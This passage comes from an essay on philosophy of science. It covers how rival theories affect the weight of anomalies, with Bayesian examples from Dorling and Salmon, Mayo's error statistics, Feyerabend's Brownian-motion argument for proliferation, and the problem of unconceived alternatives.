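Kuhn also believed something close to the converse, that scientists ignore a rival if the accepted theory is not in trouble. Of the neglected forerunners he described in the chapter after *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, he thought only Aristarchus, who proposed a sun-centred system in the third century BC, had fully anticipated a later theory. Kuhn argued that the earth-centred system of Aristarchus's day had no problems that a sun-centred one could have solved, since Ptolemy's system and its difficulties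 came later. He therefore rejected the common claim that less dogmatic Greeks could have begun modern astronomy eighteen centuries early.

The Greeks also had evidence for a stationary earth. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift against the farther ones over a year. Nobody could detect this shift, called stellar parallax, and Brown notes that its absence had already counted against a moving earth before Copernicus. Astronomers searched for it for nearly three hundred years after Copernicus before Friedrich Bessel measured it. Copernicus faced the same objection as Aristarchus and got a better hearing, which gives Kuhn some support. But much else had changed between their times, and Gingerich thought that Copernicus chose the sun-centred system for its unity and beauty, without any crisis prompting him.

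In the seventeenth century, Jean Rey, Robert Hooke and John Mayow, among others, thought that burning bodies absorb something from the air. Kuhn called the lack of a recognised trouble spot "surely one reason" they were neglected. Most chemists assumed that a reaction that could change a substance's colour, texture and volume could change its weight as well. But nobody then could collect different gases and tell them apart, so Rey and the others could not have shown what the burning bodies absorbed. The chemists who ignored them lacked both a crisis and the means to test the idea, and we cannot tell from the history which mattered more.

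Watkins offered a case in which a rival won without a crisis. Before Newton, astronomers relied on Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Newton's theory contradicts those laws as Kepler stated them, because the planets pull on one another and so do not follow exact ellipses. Yet astronomers had hardly lost confidence in Kepler. Newton mentioned one disturbance puzzling to astronomers, in Saturn's orbit whenever it passes Jupiter, but he still stated Kepler's first two laws without correcting them. Halley wrote in his review of the *Principia* that Newton had demonstrated the truth of Kepler's hypothesis.

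Kuhn's answer to such cases was that a theory may be replaced before it fails a test, but not before it stops adequately supporting a tradition of puzzle-solving. Watkins objected that every theory has unsolved puzzles and nobody knows how many are too many, so a historian can apply this standard only in hindsight. The objection is sound, but Kuhn could have given a better answer. He thought Copernicus's moving earth had created a growing crisis in the theory of motion, and Newton's theory was a theory of motion. Even so, Kepler's laws were in little trouble themselves when they lost their place as the exact description of the planets, so a rival can displace a successful theory by solving a problem in a neighbouring subject.

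Unlike the other anticipations, Leibniz's criticism of absolute space was not really a rival theory. He came very close to showing that absolute positions and motions have no function in Newton's system, but a physicist in 1720 who agreed with him would still have used Newton's laws to calculate. Physicists took up the criticism again only in the last decades of the nineteenth century, when they had begun to have trouble with the ether.

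## How can the same anomaly weigh little without a rival and much with one?

Mercury's excess motion became strong evidence against Newton's law in November 1915, when Einstein's theory gave the right figure for it, although the observations had not changed. Probability theory can explain why a new theory made such a difference.

### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the probability of a theory in the light of new evidence. Let P(T) be the probability of theory T before the evidence comes in, which statisticians call its prior. Let P(E | T) be the probability of evidence E if T is true, and P(E | not-T) its probability if T is false. Then:

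- P(T | E) = P(E | T)P(T) / [P(E | T)P(T) + P(E | not-T)P(not-T)]

The denominator adds up the probabilities of all the ways E could have happened, and the fraction is the share of that total in which T is true.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, illustrates the rule with a factory that makes can openers. A new machine makes 5,000 a day, 1 per cent of them defective, and an old one makes 1,000, 3 per cent of them defective. A can opener picked at random has a 5/6 chance of coming from the new machine. If it is defective, the chance drops to 5/8, because the new machine makes about 50 of the day's 80 defective can openers.

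The same rule is easier to use when written as odds:

- P(T | E) / P(not-T | E) = [P(T) / P(not-T)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | not-T)]

The last fraction measures how much E counts for or against T. A result can be very improbable if T is true and still not count against T, as long as it is equally improbable if T is false.

### The moon's acceleration

The philosopher Jon Dorling applied the rule to Duhem's problem in 1979, and restated his argument in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). His example is the moon's gradual acceleration. Laplace thought he had derived it from Newton's theory, and scientists hailed this as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, so the same observations now conflicted with the theory. Scientists treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment and blamed the auxiliary assumption that tides, winds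 and similar influences do not change the earth's rotation enough to matter. If the earth's rotation is slowing, the moon will seem to speed up.

Let T be Newton's theory, A the auxiliary assumption and E the observed speeding-up. Dorling guessed how a scientist of the time might have bet:

- T has a probability of 0.9 and A has 0.6, and the two are independent.
- If T and A are both true, E is impossible.
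- If A is false, E has a probability of 0.05 whether or not T is true. An unknown disturbance could have many sizes and either direction, and Dorling put the chance of a match at one in twenty.
- If T is false and A is true, E has a probability of 0.001. Dorling thought that only about 2 per cent of the alternatives to Newton, weighted by how plausible they were, would make the moon speed up by roughly the right amount. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.05 gives 0.001.

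These numbers are only illustrative, but changing one of them shows the effect of a rival. Suppose a single rival theory holds all of the remaining 0.1 probability, and that if A is true, the rival gives E a probability of 0.9.

| Step | No rival predicts E | A rival predicts E |
|---|---|---|
| E if T is true | (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.02 | 0.02 |
| E if T is false | (0.6 × 0.001) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.0206 | (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.56 |
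| T is true and E occurs | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 0.018 |
| T is false and E occurs | 0.1 × 0.0206 = 0.00206 | 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.056 |
| Probability of T after E | 0.018 / 0.02006 = 0.897 | 0.018 / 0.074 = 0.243 |

The probability of T stays close to 0.9 without a rival but falls to about 0.24 with one. E is equally improbable under T in both columns, but without a rival it is almost as improbable if T is false.

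The rival has the opposite effect on the auxiliary assumption, A. Without a rival, the probability that A is true and E occurs is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.00006. Dividing by 0.02006 lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.003. With the rival, the same steps give 0.054 / 0.074, so the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.73.

In both columns, the probability that T and A are both true falls from 0.54 to zero. The anomaly therefore shows that at least one of them is false, with or without a rival. The rival affects only how we divide the blame between T and A.

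### Why the auxiliary assumption takes the blame

The anomaly counts mainly against A even when A starts out more probable than T. Dorling checked this by giving T a probability of 0.6 and A 0.9. T fell only to 0.56, while A fell to 0.067. The difference arises because the serious alternatives to T could not explain the moon's motion either.

It also matters how precisely the rival predicts E. Suppose that every alternative to T implies that the moon speeds up, but none fixes the amount, so that E has a probability of 0.05 on each of them. The probability of T then falls to 0.78, still far above 0.24. Einstein's theory did so much damage to Newton's because it predicted the size of the excess, 43 arcseconds, and not just that there would be one.

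A failed prediction can even help a theory if other theories do worse. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents inside matter. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still counted it in favour of the idea, because without such currents they had no reason to expect any such effect. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two.

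### The catch-all

The factory has only two machines, so "not the new machine" means the old one, but "not Newton's theory" covers every other possible theory of gravitation, including those nobody has stated. Philosophers call this the *catch-all*, the hypothesis that the theory is false and something not yet specified is true.

Applying Bayes's rule to a single theory requires the probability of the evidence E under the catch-all. Some of the unstated theories in the catch-all would imply E and others would rule it out, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Salmon calls this probability "totally intractable" because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

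The gap is serious even in the simple example. Dorling estimated the probability of E at 0.001 if T is false and A is true, and his estimate included an allowance for unknown theories. If the true figure could be anything from 0 to 1, the final probability of T could be anywhere between 0.9 and 0.225.

The philosopher Abner Shimony advised giving the catch-all a fairly high prior, since scientists have often had to choose among theories before anyone had thought of the right one. This is sensible, but it does not make the anomaly count for more against T. If T's probability starts at 0.5 instead of 0.9 and no rival predicts E, it falls only to 0.49.

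In a chapter of the book *Error and Inference*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo attacks the Bayesian use of the catch-all. A review of the book, also titled *Error and Inference* (2011), objects that "catch-all" is just an odd name for what statisticians call the alternative hypothesis. That objection is fair when the alternatives form a known list, such as all the possible biases of a coin, but nobody has such a list for theories of gravitation.

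### Comparing two theories

Salmon's solution is to stop asking how probable one theory is and to compare two theories that people actually have. Write the rule once for T₁ and once for T₂, and divide. The bottom line is the same in both, so it cancels, and the catch-all goes with it:

- P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

In the example, E has a probability of 0.02 under T and 0.56 under the rival, so E favours the rival by 28 to 1. This comparison doesn't require knowing what an unstated theory would predict.

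Salmon presents this as support for Kuhn's view that scientists always choose between theories, but his reason differs from Kuhn's. He thinks a comparison needs only probabilities that people have some hope of estimating.

Comparing two theories can show which is better but not whether either is any good. In 1831 David Brewster raised a difficulty for the wave theory of light. Certain gases absorb some very narrow bands of colour from sunlight and let the neighbouring colours through. Brewster could not see how waves in an ether would behave like this, but the particle theory he preferred could not explain it either. Salmon says that, with hindsight, the catch-all (the hypothesis that neither theory is true) looked very strong at this point. His formula could not have shown this, because it leaves out the catch-all.

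Salmon also has to deal with auxiliary assumptions, since a theory's supporters can often find one that makes an awkward result probable. He calls these "plausible scenarios" and assesses each theory together with its scenario. An implausible scenario gives the pair a low prior probability. Vulcan was one such addition to Newton's law, and each failed search for the planet made the pair less plausible.

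### How probable is a theory that someone has just invented?

Even when E favours the rival by 28 to 1, the choice depends on the priors. Suppose two physicists both give T a prior of 0.9. If one gives the rival only 0.01, T remains ahead by about 3 to 1. If the other gives it 0.1, the rival leads by about 3 to 1. The two agree about the evidence but prefer different theories, much as Kuhn expected. He argued that scientists who used the same formula would still have to fill it in with personal judgments.

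Salmon wants such judgments to reflect how often similar hypotheses have succeeded. He would consider whether a theory is consistent with accepted laws, how simple it is for its field, how closely it resembles ideas that have worked, and whether it comes from a competent scientist. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, asks what "similar" means and how knowing the success rate would help. If 60 per cent of similar hypotheses have succeeded, that does not show whether this one will. Her objection is especially strong for a new fundamental theory, because there are few others to compare it with.

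Someone who had left only 0.001 for everything except Newton's theory cannot give Einstein's theory 0.1 without lowering the probability of Newton's. Bayes's rule is for updating probabilities on new evidence, but the evidence was already known when Einstein's theory appeared in 1915. The two columns of the table therefore describe two people with different starting beliefs, and applying the rule would not move anyone from the first column to the second.

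It is also easy to invent a theory that fits a known anomaly. Hall amended the law of gravity to fit Mercury, so his law made the 43 arcseconds as probable as Einstein's theory did. Salmon points out that evidence implied by both of two theories cannot change anyone's preference between them. Only other evidence, such as the moon's motion, could count against Hall's law.

### Finding a misfit without a rival

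Mayo thinks the whole approach has the wrong starting point. She points out that swapping the numbers Dorling gave T and A puts the blame on T. In her view, Dorling's calculation can reconstruct a scientist's verdict but cannot show that the verdict was right.

She also objects to the figure of 0.003 for A, because the anomaly gives scientists reason to say that A might be wrong but no positive evidence that it is. The case of Mercury supports her objection. If A is the assumption that astronomers already knew about all the matter near the sun, then by Dorling's numbers they should have been 99.7 per cent certain before 1915 that there was unseen matter there. That confidence would have come entirely from the lack of a rival theory, and it would have been misplaced.

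Mayo's alternative is *error statistics*, which assigns probabilities to the results of tests and not to theories. Mayo (2004) holds that data are evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have exposed the hypothesis if it were wrong. To decide whether an auxiliary assumption caused an anomaly, scientists should test that assumption. One set of results from the 1919 eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction for the bending of starlight. The astronomer Arthur Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, blamed a distorted mirror. According to Mayo, nobody cared how strongly he believed it, and the argument was about whether the data showed signs of the distortion.

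Error statistics also includes tests that need no rival. Spanos (2024), in *On Frequentist Testing*, uses the example of a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 flips. If the coin is fair and the flips are independent, 17 or more heads come up only about once in 776 sets of 20 flips. Getting 17 heads is therefore good reason to suspect that something is wrong, even without any idea what it is.

A supporter of Bayes's rule can object that improbability alone proves nothing. Any exact sequence of 20 flips of a fair coin has a probability of less than one in a million, and one of them always happens. Mayo (2013), in *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, accepts that an improbable outcome is not enough. Scientists must also show that they can reproduce the effect, and they must choose what to measure. She notes that this choice implies a direction in which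 the model might fail. Someone who counts heads is looking for a biased coin and will miss a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. A test without a rival theory therefore still relies on some idea of how the model could fail.

### Which assumption is at fault?

Seventeen heads may mean that the coin is biased or that the flips are not independent. Spanos suggests checking independence separately with a runs test, which counts unbroken strings of the same result. If the flips are independent and the bias is constant, all 1,140 possible orders of 17 heads and 3 tails are equally probable, however biased the coin is. Only two of them have all the heads in one run and all the tails in another. If the flips came out in either of those orders, a constant bias would be a poor explanation.

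This narrows the search but still leaves several possible explanations. The flips might affect one another, or someone might have switched coins partway through. Mayo warns against picking one such explanation just because the test has ruled out the original model. A small probability in such a test shows that there is a flaw somewhere but not where it is, so Duhem's problem remains.

Scientists can make progress by testing the auxiliary assumptions one at a time, and Bayes's rule can show how much this helps. Keep all the other numbers in the example the same, but suppose that earlier tests had made people more confident of A before they learned of E:

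| Probability of A before E | T after E, no rival | T after E, with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.0005 |

An anomaly can therefore count heavily against a theory even when it has no rival, but only if people are almost certain of everything else that went into the prediction. Wu's experiment on parity came close to meeting this condition, because her result depended on few other assumptions. The search for Vulcan fell well short, because it left Seeliger's dust as a possible explanation. The search was still useful once there was a rival. Raising the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.95 makes almost no difference to the probability of T without a rival, but with one, the probability of T ends up at 0.03 instead of 0.24.

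## Are there anomalies that only a rival theory can reveal?

Astronomers already recognised the Mercury anomaly before Einstein's theory gave it new weight. Feyerabend argued that in other cases people may know a fact but be unable to tell that it refutes their theory until somebody develops an alternative.

Feyerabend attacked what he called the autonomy principle, the assumption that the facts that could refute a theory are available whether or not anyone considers alternatives to it. Tambolo (2015), in *A tale of three theories*, quotes his objection from 1963: "There exist also facts which cannot be unearthed except with the help of alternatives". If he was right, people who test a single theory on its own will miss some of the evidence against it. He wanted scientists to work with a set of theories that all fit the known facts but contradict one another.

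Feyerabend advocated a policy of *proliferation*, under which scientists should invent and develop theories that contradict the accepted one, even when it is succeeding. He objected that in Kuhn's normal science, a community with only one theory might overlook a refutation and so never reach the crisis.

Feyerabend took the argument and its main example from the physicist David Bohm. Bohm and his colleague Jean-Pierre Vigier had tried to explain quantum mechanics by processes at a deeper level that nobody could observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, critics at a symposium in 1957 accused them of bringing untestable metaphysics into physics. They answered that atoms had once been just as hidden, until Einstein made a prediction about Brownian motion that others could test.

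### What the second law forbids

Brownian motion is named after the botanist Robert Brown, who described the jittering of microscopic particles in water in 1828. Earlier observers could not distinguish it from the swimming of tiny creatures, because their lenses were too poor.

Brownian motion matters to physics because of the second law of thermodynamics. In the version relevant here, the law rules out a machine that draws heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turns it into work without any other change. Popper, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *Karl Popper on brownian motion and the 2. law of thermodynamics*, describes it as a machine that could lift a weight just by cooling down. A ship with such an engine could cross the ocean on the heat of the seawater. Physicists call this a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. The first law, which states that energy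 is conserved, would allow it because it would not create any energy.

A particle moving through water loses energy to friction, which warms the water slightly. Brownian particles are so small that they should stop almost at once, but they never do, so something must keep replacing the energy they lose. If that energy comes from light shining on the microscope slide, the motion is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics. But if it comes from the heat of the water, which is at the same temperature throughout, the motion violates the law.

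Nineteenth-century physicists disagreed about what heat is. Classical thermodynamics relates heat, work and temperature without any claim about what matter consists of. Some of its supporters, the *energeticists*, of whom the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald was the best known, thought that matter is continuous and that atoms were an untestable hypothesis. Atomists such as Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann developed the *kinetic theory*, which explains heat as the motion of molecules. On this theory, a particle suspended in water jitters because molecules strike it from all sides and the blows do not quite cancel out. The second law of thermodynamics then holds only as a matter of probability. Exceptions are too small to notice in a kettle of water, but they can be noticed in the motion of a particle small enough for the blows to move it.

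### Why nobody could check directly

Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), asked what it would take to prove, without the kinetic theory, that a Brownian particle breaks the second law. An experimenter would have to do two things:

- follow the particle's exact motion, to find the changes in its kinetic energy and the energy it spends pushing through the liquid
- measure temperature and heat flow in the surrounding liquid precisely enough to show that the liquid had lost the same amount of energy as heat

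Some rough figures show how difficult this is. According to the kinetic theory, a particle one micrometre across (a thousandth of a millimetre) and as dense as water typically moves at nearly three millimetres per second in any given direction. But the water changes the particle's speed and direction within about a ten-millionth of a second. Someone who notes its position once a second will typically find it has moved less than a micrometre, and so calculate a speed about three thousand times too low.

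The heat is even harder to measure. The particle's kinetic energy is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If all of it came from a volume of water equal to the particle's own, that water would cool by about three billionths of a degree. Sirtes and Oberheim's *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies* quotes the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski, who in 1912 called the experimental confirmation of such changes in energy "totally hopeless".

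Feyerabend also considered the possibility that a particle might someday, by chance, take up enough heat for an instrument to detect the loss. But nobody could repeat the observation, so physicists would have good reason to distrust it.

Feyerabend later wrote in *Against Method* that a direct refutation is impossible "because of the structure of the world in which we live". That is too strong for the first of the two measurements, since physicists at the University of Texas at Austin reported in 2010 that they had measured the instantaneous speed of a glass bead jittering in air. But nobody could have made either measurement in 1905.

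### Einstein's prediction

Einstein was looking for facts that would establish that atoms exist. He worked out from the kinetic theory that microscopic particles in a liquid must move visibly, and he later recalled that he had not known people had long been observing this. He wrote in his 1905 paper that if the predicted motion occurred, classical thermodynamics could not be exactly true even of bodies large enough to see in a microscope, and that if it did not, this would be a weighty argument against the kinetic theory.

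He avoided the problem of speed by predicting displacement, the distance between a particle's position at the start and its position some time later. The derivation has three steps:

- Suspended particles behave like very large molecules, so they spread from crowded regions into emptier ones. A force F on each particle exactly balances this spreading when nF = kT(dn/dx). Here n is the number of particles per unit of volume, x is position, T is the absolute temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to the energy of a molecule.
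- The force would also pull a sphere of radius a through a liquid of viscosity η at a speed of F/(6πηa). When the two effects balance, the force carries as many particles one way as diffusion carries the other, so nF/(6πηa) = D(dn/dx), where D measures how fast the particles diffuse. Combining the two equations gives D = kT/(6πηa).
- A particle that moves at random is as likely to go left as right, so its average displacement is zero. But the average of the squared displacement grows steadily with time t, and equals 2Dt.

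The typical displacement in one direction is the square root of that average:

- displacement = √(2Dt) = √(kTt / 3πηa)

For a particle one micrometre across, a is 0.5 micrometres. In water at 17 °C, T is 290 kelvin and η is about 0.00108 pascal-seconds, which makes D about 0.393 square micrometres per second. The typical displacement is then:

- after one second, √(2 × 0.393 × 1) = 0.9 micrometres
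- after one minute, √(2 × 0.393 × 60) = 6.9 micrometres

Einstein's own figures were 0.8 and about 6, because he used a higher value for the viscosity of water.

The particle gets only about eight times as far in sixty times as long, whereas a steady current in the water would carry it sixty times as far. Experimenters could therefore test both the size of the displacement and how it grows with time. The formula also explains why the particle seems to have no definite speed. Dividing distance by time gives 0.9 micrometres per second for readings a second apart, but only about 0.1 for readings a minute apart.

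### What Perrin measured

The French physicist Jean Perrin tested the prediction between 1908 and 1911. To use the formula, he needed to know the particles' radius, so he made tiny spheres of gamboge, a plant resin, and sorted them by size in a centrifuge. He and his students then followed single grains under a microscope and marked their positions at regular intervals, such as every thirty seconds. The displacements grew with the square root of the time, as Einstein had predicted.

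Perrin also used the formula in reverse. Boltzmann's constant is the gas constant divided by Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance. He could therefore calculate Avogadro's number from the measured displacements, and got about 7 × 10²³ (the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³). He got much the same result by counting the grains at different heights in a still liquid, where they thin out with height as air does in the atmosphere.

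Perrin's results refuted classical thermodynamics indirectly. He did not measure any exchange of heat, and the theory gave no figure for the grains' displacement that his results could contradict. But the grains moved as far as they should if the heat motion of molecules was driving them. If it was, heat was turning into motion in a liquid at a single temperature, which the theory rules out.

Smoluchowski concluded in 1912 that the usual version of the second law was "surely not right". The physicist Leonard Ornstein suggested restricting it to systems so large that chance fluctuations rarely matter, and modern textbooks often state that restriction. According to Sirtes and Oberheim, even Ostwald came to accept that classical thermodynamics had only limited validity.

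### What did the kinetic theory contribute?

The case could support any of three claims about what a rival theory does:

- It led people to look.
- It showed that a known fact was relevant to the accepted theory.
- People needed it to prove that the fact refuted the accepted theory.

Brown described Brownian motion decades before Maxwell and Boltzmann, so its discovery did not depend on the kinetic theory. But the theory did lead physicists to make the decisive measurements. Before Einstein, they had little reason to average the squares of displacements for particles of known radius. Sirtes and Oberheim therefore go too far when they write that the confirming observations were available before the kinetic theory, because people had seen the motion but had not taken these measurements.

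There is better evidence that the kinetic theory showed a known fact to be relevant. The French physicist Louis Georges Gouy was the first to argue that Brownian motion conflicts with the second law, sixty years after Brown's paper and about twenty years after Maxwell and Boltzmann had developed the kinetic theory of gases. Until then, a supporter of classical thermodynamics could reasonably regard the motion as a puzzle about small currents, or as a problem for some other science.

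The sixty-year delay is a little misleading, because physicists did not state the second law until about 1850. Someone who did not believe in molecules could also have asked where the particle gets its energy. The delay therefore shows that the kinetic theory helped people recognise the conflict, but not that they needed the theory to do so.

Feyerabend's argument depends on the claim about proof, and this is the one his critics have disputed.

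### Did Gouy refute the second law without a rival?

Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, argued that physicists did not need an alternative theory to describe Brownian motion in a way that directly refutes thermodynamics, and did not think at the time that they needed one. His evidence was a series of experiments that Gouy published between 1888 and 1895. Gouy varied the outside influences that might be causing the motion one at a time, and the motion stayed the same. He concluded that the particle and the liquid form a closed system, in which the second law implies that the particle should come to rest.

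This argument does not require measuring heat, because if no energy is coming in from outside, the particle must be getting it from the liquid. Laymon still thought that a successful rival provides extra support for the description of the experiment that refutes the old theory. In his view, the kinetic theory made the refutation more secure but was not necessary for it.

Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, defended Feyerabend by arguing that Gouy could exclude only the causes he had thought of, and that the particles might have been drawing on an unknown energy source. Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy reached his conclusion before the discovery of X-rays. Radioactivity, discovered in 1896, is an even better example of such a source. Perrin pointed out that particles still jitter in drops of liquid sealed inside quartz for thousands of years, which seems to exclude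 any source that would run down. But uranium gives off energy for billions of years without any outside supply, and a physicist in 1888 would not have known to test for anything like it.

Couvalis concluded that nobody had refuted the second law before experiments confirmed the predictions of the kinetic theory. He also thought that nobody could have refuted it without confirming the remarkable predictions of a rival theory.

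Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy was himself a fervent atomist. Laymon had acknowledged that Gouy used models like Maxwell's, but maintained that the concept of an atom does not appear in Gouy's arguments. They reply that a paradigm is more than a single concept, and they believe that Gouy could draw his conclusion only because he shared the atomists' laws, models and standards.

This point is weaker than the one about unknown energy sources. An argument can be good whatever led someone to think of it, and an energeticist could have repeated Gouy's experiments without believing in atoms. Gouy's atomism may well explain why he saw the importance of the motion when others had not. That supports the claim about relevance, but it does not show that the proof needed a rival theory.

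### Why the energeticists held out

Gouy's experiments did make the energeticists take Brownian motion seriously as a possible refutation of the second law. They could answer by finding a cause compatible with the law, or by showing that the kinetic theory could not explain the motion either. Sirtes and Oberheim find both responses in the historical record. Even after Gouy, the most widely accepted explanation was Sigmund Exner's, that heat or light sets up small currents in the liquid. Others proposed surface tension or electrical forces. Exner in 1900 and Duclaux in 1908 argued that the kinetic theory gave no satisfactory account.

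The energeticists also had different standards from the atomists. Boltzmann thought a theory should build a picture of the world, and that more abstract pictures are more powerful. Ostwald thought scientists should confine themselves to equations and their testable consequences, and that mechanical models only created pseudo-problems. His side could point to successful work on chemical equilibrium and the liquefaction of gases that didn't require atoms. The two sides even meant different things by "temperature", since an atomist could assign a temperature to a single bouncing molecule and an energeticist could not.

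Some people who were not committed energeticists also doubted Gouy's argument. The mathematician Henri Poincaré presented Boltzmann's ideas and Gouy's results in a lecture at St Louis in 1904, but said that nothing yet proved that the principles of thermodynamics would not emerge from the fight "victorious and intact".

Perrin's results were more persuasive partly because the two sides could agree on how far a grain had moved even if they disagreed about heat. Perrin could also answer the worry about unknown energy sources better than Gouy could. A hidden source might have produced jittering of almost any strength, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it moved the grains the distance Einstein had calculated.

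Perrin made an unknown source of energy very improbable, though still logically possible. Gouy's method could in principle have done the same if physicists had excluded enough causes, but in 1904 they were far from certain that they knew every source of energy. Couvalis is therefore right that Gouy had not settled the matter, but wrong that only a rival theory could ever have settled it. Physicists needed one in practice, given what they knew and could measure.

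### How much does one case show?

Sirtes and Oberheim argue that a single case of this kind is enough to refute Kuhn's account. They take him to claim that the anomalies behind revolutions always come from failed attempts to solve puzzles within the old paradigm. Brownian motion does refute that claim, because classical thermodynamics had not led anyone to expect the particles to stop jittering, and an atomist brought the problem to the energeticists from outside.

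One case cannot show that most anomalies need a rival theory to reveal them. Hahn and Strassmann noticed theirs without one, as did the physiologists who recorded the "funny" current. Nobody can work out the proportion from history, because any refuting facts that are still hidden are missing from the record.

Sirtes and Oberheim defend proliferation, arguing that since we cannot know what we are missing, scientists should develop alternatives even to theories that face no serious anomalies. But developing a theory takes years, most alternatives fail, and an unknown benefit does not automatically justify the work. Tambolo reports that the philosopher Hilary Putnam found it "curious" to want a supply of alternative explanations that will later turn out to be false. The kinetic theory was also an unusually useful rival because, unlike a mere belief in atoms, it was exact enough to predict a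 distance in micrometres that Perrin could measure.

Feyerabend also defended proliferation on the grounds that people who have only one theory standardise their instruments and their ways of interpreting results, and put awkward findings aside. With several theories, a finding that does not fit one may fit another, so people are less likely to neglect it. He later stopped requiring the alternatives to fit the known facts. Tambolo quotes him from 1965 as saying that even "antediluvian, preposterous ideas" might one day overthrow modern ones, as had happened with the sun-centred system and atoms. This makes the policy harder to follow, because researchers have no way to decide which of countless discarded ideas deserve their time.

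A rival can also make an accepted theory more secure, because taking the rival seriously can lead to a severe test that the accepted theory passes. Feyerabend suggested in 1962 that quantum mechanics might be another case of hidden refutation, and that physicists might need a wider theory like Bohm's to expose it. The best-known test came from John Bell, who sided with Einstein against the orthodox view. In 1964 he proved that if distant particles cannot influence each other, no theory of hidden processes can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Experiments agreed with quantum mechanics, and Feyerabend later called this the most dramatic confirmation of the orthodox view.

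### Kuhn's best reply

Kuhn accepted that scientists cannot refute a theory without an alternative, and he had described how alternatives make existing anomalies look more serious. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend used these views against him, asking why scientists should not then start producing alternatives at once.

Feyerabend accepted Kuhn's point that it is reasonable to keep a promising theory despite its difficulties. But he wanted some scientists to do this while others developed rivals, instead of a whole field alternating between the two. He argued that physics had worked this way in the nineteenth century, when mechanics, the classical theory of heat and Maxwell's electromagnetism were all in use and contradicted one another. He thought the conflicts among them brought down classical physics.

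Kuhn's best reply uses the same history. Maxwell and Boltzmann developed the kinetic theory of gases to extend Newton's mechanics, not to carry out a policy of proliferation. They used it to explain pressure and diffusion, which is the kind of work Kuhn called normal science. Einstein's formula also relied on established results about friction in liquids. It took about forty years of such work to get from Boltzmann's first papers to a prediction that Perrin could test. Physicists who switched readily between theories, as Feyerabend recommended, might never have got that far.

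On this account, the refutation came from two groups that each stuck to their own paradigm. Kuhn allowed in his Postscript that work in one specialty can cause a crisis in another, so he could accept the case with little change to his view. Sirtes and Oberheim answer that the case shows more than Kuhn conceded. When Kelvin's calculation of the earth's age led Darwin to revise his theory, for example, one science supplied evidence against another. With Brownian motion, physicists already had the evidence but needed the rival theory to recognise it as a refutation.

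Kuhn's reply also requires both groups to survive, although they were competing to explain the same phenomena. If Ostwald had persuaded his colleagues in the 1890s to stop working on atoms, nobody would have had a reason to calculate how far a particle should move in a minute, and Brownian motion might have remained a curiosity. Once a community has settled on a paradigm, Kuhn's account gives it no reason to keep a competitor going.

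The case therefore supports a modest form of proliferation. Most researchers can spend their careers on a single theory, as long as the field also supports some who work on another. Feyerabend came close to this position when he credited progress in physics to a "proliferating minority" and to the experimenters who took its strange predictions seriously.

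## What if nobody has thought of the better theory?

Astronomers puzzled over Mercury's excess motion for decades before anyone had a theory that fully accounted for it. If scientists give up a theory only when they have another to replace it, a false theory can survive either because there is too little evidence against it or because nobody has thought of a better one. Philosophers use the term *unconceived alternative* for a theory that would fit the evidence as well as the accepted one but that nobody has yet thought of.

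### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often defend a theory by arguing that it explains the evidence better than its competitors. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that they can compare only the theories somebody has proposed, so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. To conclude that the winner is probably true, scientists would also need reason to believe that the true theory is probably among those proposed.

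Suppose the evidence makes one theory 28 times as probable as its only rival. If the two theories have a combined probability of 0.95, the more probable one has a probability of about 0.92. If their combined probability is only 0.10, with the rest assigned to the catch-all, the more probable one has a probability below 0.10.

Van Fraassen believed that "there are many theories, perhaps never yet formulated", that explain the evidence at least as well as the best available ones (quoted in Ruhmkorff 2011, *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*).

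The philosopher Peter Lipton replied that scientists rank new theories using theories they already accept. If they were bad at thinking of true theories, these background theories would be false and their rankings unreliable. So van Fraassen could not accept that scientists rank theories well while doubting that they ever think of true ones. This is a fair point, but a ranking can be reliable when the background theories are only roughly right. Astronomers who didn't know the true law of gravity could still see that Hall's amended law failed for the moon.

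### Stanford's argument from heredity

The bad-lot argument shows that a better theory might be missing. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued in 2006, in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, that one usually is. He was concerned with cases in which scientists list the possible explanations, rule out all but one and accept the one that is left. This method is reliable only if the list includes every serious possibility. His argument has three steps:

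- Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported equally well.
- Later scientists accepted those alternatives, so they were serious possibilities and not philosophers' inventions.
- Present-day scientists are probably in the same position, at least when they theorise about things far removed from everyday observation.

Stanford concluded that we should use our best fundamental theories without literally believing them.

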